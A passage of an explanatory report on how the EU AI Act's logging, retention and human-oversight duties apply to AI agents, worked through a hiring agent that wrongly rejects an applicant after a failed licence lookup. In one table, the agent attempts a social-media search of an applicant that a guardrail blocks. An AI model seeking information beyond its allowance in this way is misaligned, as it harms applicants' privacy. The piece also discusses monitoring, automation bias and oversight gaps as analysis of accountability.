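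- Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification by itself. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, takes this from the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for an accounting job. Its agent reads each CV, looks up the applicant's professional licence through an outside service and gives a score out of 100. Anyone who scores below 60 goes on a list of proposed rejections, which a recruiter approves before the agent sends the emails. The licence service times out for one applicant, so the agent treats her as unlicensed and scores her 52, and she receives a rejection.

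The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines both terms alongside the text. Here the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own screening agent would be both.

### The start dates after the 2026 amendments

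None of these duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days before the first were due to begin:

| High-risk group | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some guidance, including AKOS's, still gives the old date.

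A system that is already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first copy was put on the market. If the software company lawfully sold its screening agent to one employer before 2 December 2027, it could still sell the same agent to others in 2029 without meeting the logging duty. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

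The exemption suits a machine that stays the same for years better than it suits an agent. The amending law does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change in design, so a provider that switches models every few months would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

### What Article 12 requires in the log

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logging must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

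- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its sale;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 12 lists what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

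The last item, the approver's name, is the field that was missing from the refund trace. The Act requires it when a system matches a face to a database but has no equivalent requirement when a system rejects a job application. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, guardrail decisions, refusals or approval prompts for any system.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, calls the record-keeping requirements strict, which fairly describes the duty to keep a log. The Act is less strict about the log's contents, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that it gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

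A provider therefore has to work from the three purposes to the events. The last column below is an interpretation of the text, not settled law:

| Event in the screening run | Why it might belong in the log | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| The licence service times out, and the agent scores the applicant as unlicensed | A fault that can wrongly exclude people | Strong |
| The agent cannot read a scanned CV and skips it | An applicant goes without an assessment | Strong |
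| The provider replaces the model | Possibly a substantial modification | Strong |
| A guardrail blocks a search of an applicant's social media | The agent tried to use information it should not have | Moderate |
| The recruiter approves the rejections | The employer needs it to monitor how people use the system | Moderate |
| A licence lookup succeeds | Useful only if someone later has to reconstruct a decision | Weak |

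One screening agent could log every tool call and another only errors, and both could comply. The one that logs only errors might not record the timeout if the harness passed it to the model as an ordinary result.

Article 12 also concerns what the system is able to record, and does not expressly require the employer to switch on every kind of logging. This matters because agent software often leaves out message content by default. The provider can close this gap by including the necessary settings in its instructions for use, which the employer must follow.

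Some risks appear only across many runs. Suppose that, of the 400 applicants, the agent rejected 30 of the 60 who had a career break (50%) and 85 of the other 340 (25%). No single trace would show the difference. An auditor would need every applicant's outcome and a way to tell who had a career break. A random 10% sample would include only about six applicants with a career break, too few to compare the rejection rates reliably.

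### Keeping the logs for six months

The provider must keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

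If the screening agent runs on the software company's servers, the employer may control very little of the log. The licence service is a third company, and its record of the timeout may be outside both parties' control. Article 25 partly deals with this by requiring the provider and its suppliers of tools, models and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

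The earliest of the four intrusions in Anthropic's cases came to light after about seven months. By then, a company that kept logs for only the six-month minimum could have deleted the evidence. The minimum is also much shorter than the period for penalties under the Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement.

The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but only for systems in its remit. These include many agents whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. A national authority would normally oversee a screening agent built on another company's model. In either case, an order to retain logs cannot recover any that the company has already deleted.

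### Oversight, over-reliance and the stop button

Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
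- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must build these abilities in or specify measures for the deployer to take. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

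Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, except, again, in remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses can be exempt from this rule. For other systems, the Act is fairly close to what Anthropic recommends to regulators.

In the example, the recruiter receives a list of 115 proposed rejections and can approve them all with one click. Reading each application for one minute would take almost two hours. A warning about automation bias on that screen might satisfy part of Article 14, but awareness is a weak protection. Anthropic's paid testers knew someone was evaluating them and still approved most dangerous commands. The screen would help more if it showed that one score was based on a failed lookup.

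The stop button is also less useful without the log. Suppose the recruiter notices the problem after the agent has sent 70 of the 115 emails. Stopping the run spares the other 45 applicants a premature rejection, but to correct the first 70, the employer needs a record of who received one and why. If the log has no field for the recruiter's decision, the question of whether anyone reviewed the list is also undecidable in Nian and colleagues' sense.

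### The standards are late

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Providers could then rely on an agreed list of events to log instead of defending their own.

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in its July 2026 amendments and gave the delay in preparing these standards as a main reason. In 2025, ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, numbered 24970. An international standard does not create the presumption of conformity by itself, so providers would still need a European version with a published reference.

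The Commission must publish a template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems begin. Logs have to support that monitoring, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to change what its agent records.

For now, the detailed rules barely mention agents. The amendments list "Agentic AI" under other emerging technologies, in a set of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve those bodies. The maker of a screening agent would therefore judge for itself whether the agent's logs were adequate before putting it on the market.

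### A good trace and no answer for the applicant

Even a complete log might not help the rejected accountant. A developer with access to the trace could find the timeout in minutes, but the accountant has only an email, which contains no sign of the failed lookup.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of agent systems. When users stop watching each step, the surrounding software takes over the checking, and its records mainly serve developers. A company can then present detailed monitoring as accountability even though the people affected cannot question a decision or have it corrected.

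Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents and related systems, 46 of them research papers. They counted how many clearly described each of these functions:

| Function | Documents with a clear description |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A pause or check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check that is independent of the agent | 4 |
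| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for a person to challenge an action | 1 |

The single document in the last row concerned the design of contestable AI in general, not a particular agent.

The counts are weaker evidence than the argument, because one person did the main coding and the sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail. A research paper on a coding agent has to explain the agent's tools but has no reason to describe a complaints procedure, which a company might keep in its terms of service or with its human resources department. Another 28 documents described some way to challenge an action but left out important details. Shi and DiFranzo accept that their results show what the public can find out about these systems rather than which controls exist.

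The AI Act gives the accountant more than most of those documents would. The employer must tell her that it used a high-risk system in a decision about her. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 85 lets her complain to an authority.

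How useful these rights are still depends on what the agent recorded. If the log includes the failed lookup, the employer can explain that the agent found no licence, and the applicant can send a copy. If it includes only the score of 52, the employer may only be able to tell her that her application did not meet its criteria. These rights also do not entitle her to see the log or receive a new decision.

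Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that the affected person also receives. The rejection email could include a reference number, the name of whoever handles challenges and the available remedies. The accountant could then ask for a review without needing access to the employer's software, and the reviewer could use the number to find the right trace.

### The privacy case for keeping less

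That doesn't mean the employer should store everything. A CV contains an address, a work history and sometimes details of illness or family life, and a full trace may hold many copies of it. Most of the 400 applicants will never work for the company, and a leak could harm them long after they applied. The trace also records how quickly the recruiter clicked through the list, which helps an auditor but also lets a manager monitor the recruiter. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised surveillance concerns and met resistance inside organizations.

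Data protection law still applies to personal data in the logs, so an employer cannot use Article 12 of the Act to justify keeping every CV indefinitely.

One reply is role-based access, in which the employer stores one underlying record and each group sees only the part it needs:

| Reader | Needs to see | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | The decision, the main reasons, who is responsible and how to challenge it | Other applicants' data |
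| Recruiter | The score, the evidence for it and any failed checks | Technical details of the run |
| Developer | Errors, timing and tool calls | Names and addresses |
| Auditor | Approvals, rule and model versions, and the links between steps | CVs unrelated to the audit |

Every view should carry the same identifier, so that the explanation the applicant receives matches what the auditor finds. Access limits don't reduce the harm if someone steals the whole store. They also need their own log of who read what.

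The other reply is to limit how long the employer keeps each kind of data. It might delete the full text after six months and keep a short record of the score, the reasons and the approval for longer. If an applicant complained, it would preserve the full trace of her case until the dispute ended, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest. It could also keep a fingerprint of each CV file, made with a hash function. If the accountant later supplied her own copy, an auditor could check whether the agent had received the same file, even if the employer had not stored the CV.

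Deletion makes a fault harder to find when it affects many people who don't know about it. If the licence service had failed for every applicant from one region, perhaps none of them would complain within six months. Anyone investigating later could find the pattern only if the short records included failed lookups.

Checking for discrimination is the hardest case, because it may require data on ethnicity or health that the employer would otherwise avoid collecting. The 2026 amendments allow companies to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. The company must use safeguards such as pseudonyms, control and document who has access, and not pass the data to others. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These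 conditions would be a sensible model for the rest of the log.

### The voluntary route in the United States

The United States has taken a voluntary approach with the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

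The accord is moving faster than the AI Act, whose first high-risk duties are still a year away, and it brings in outside auditors, whereas the Act would let the maker of a screening agent assess itself. But the accord is voluntary, and its commitments come from a few large developers. It might cover the company that made the screening agent's underlying model, but not the smaller firm that sells the agent or the employer that uses it. Until the standards appear, it is also unclear whether auditors can rely on the companies' records to include tool calls, blocks and approvals.
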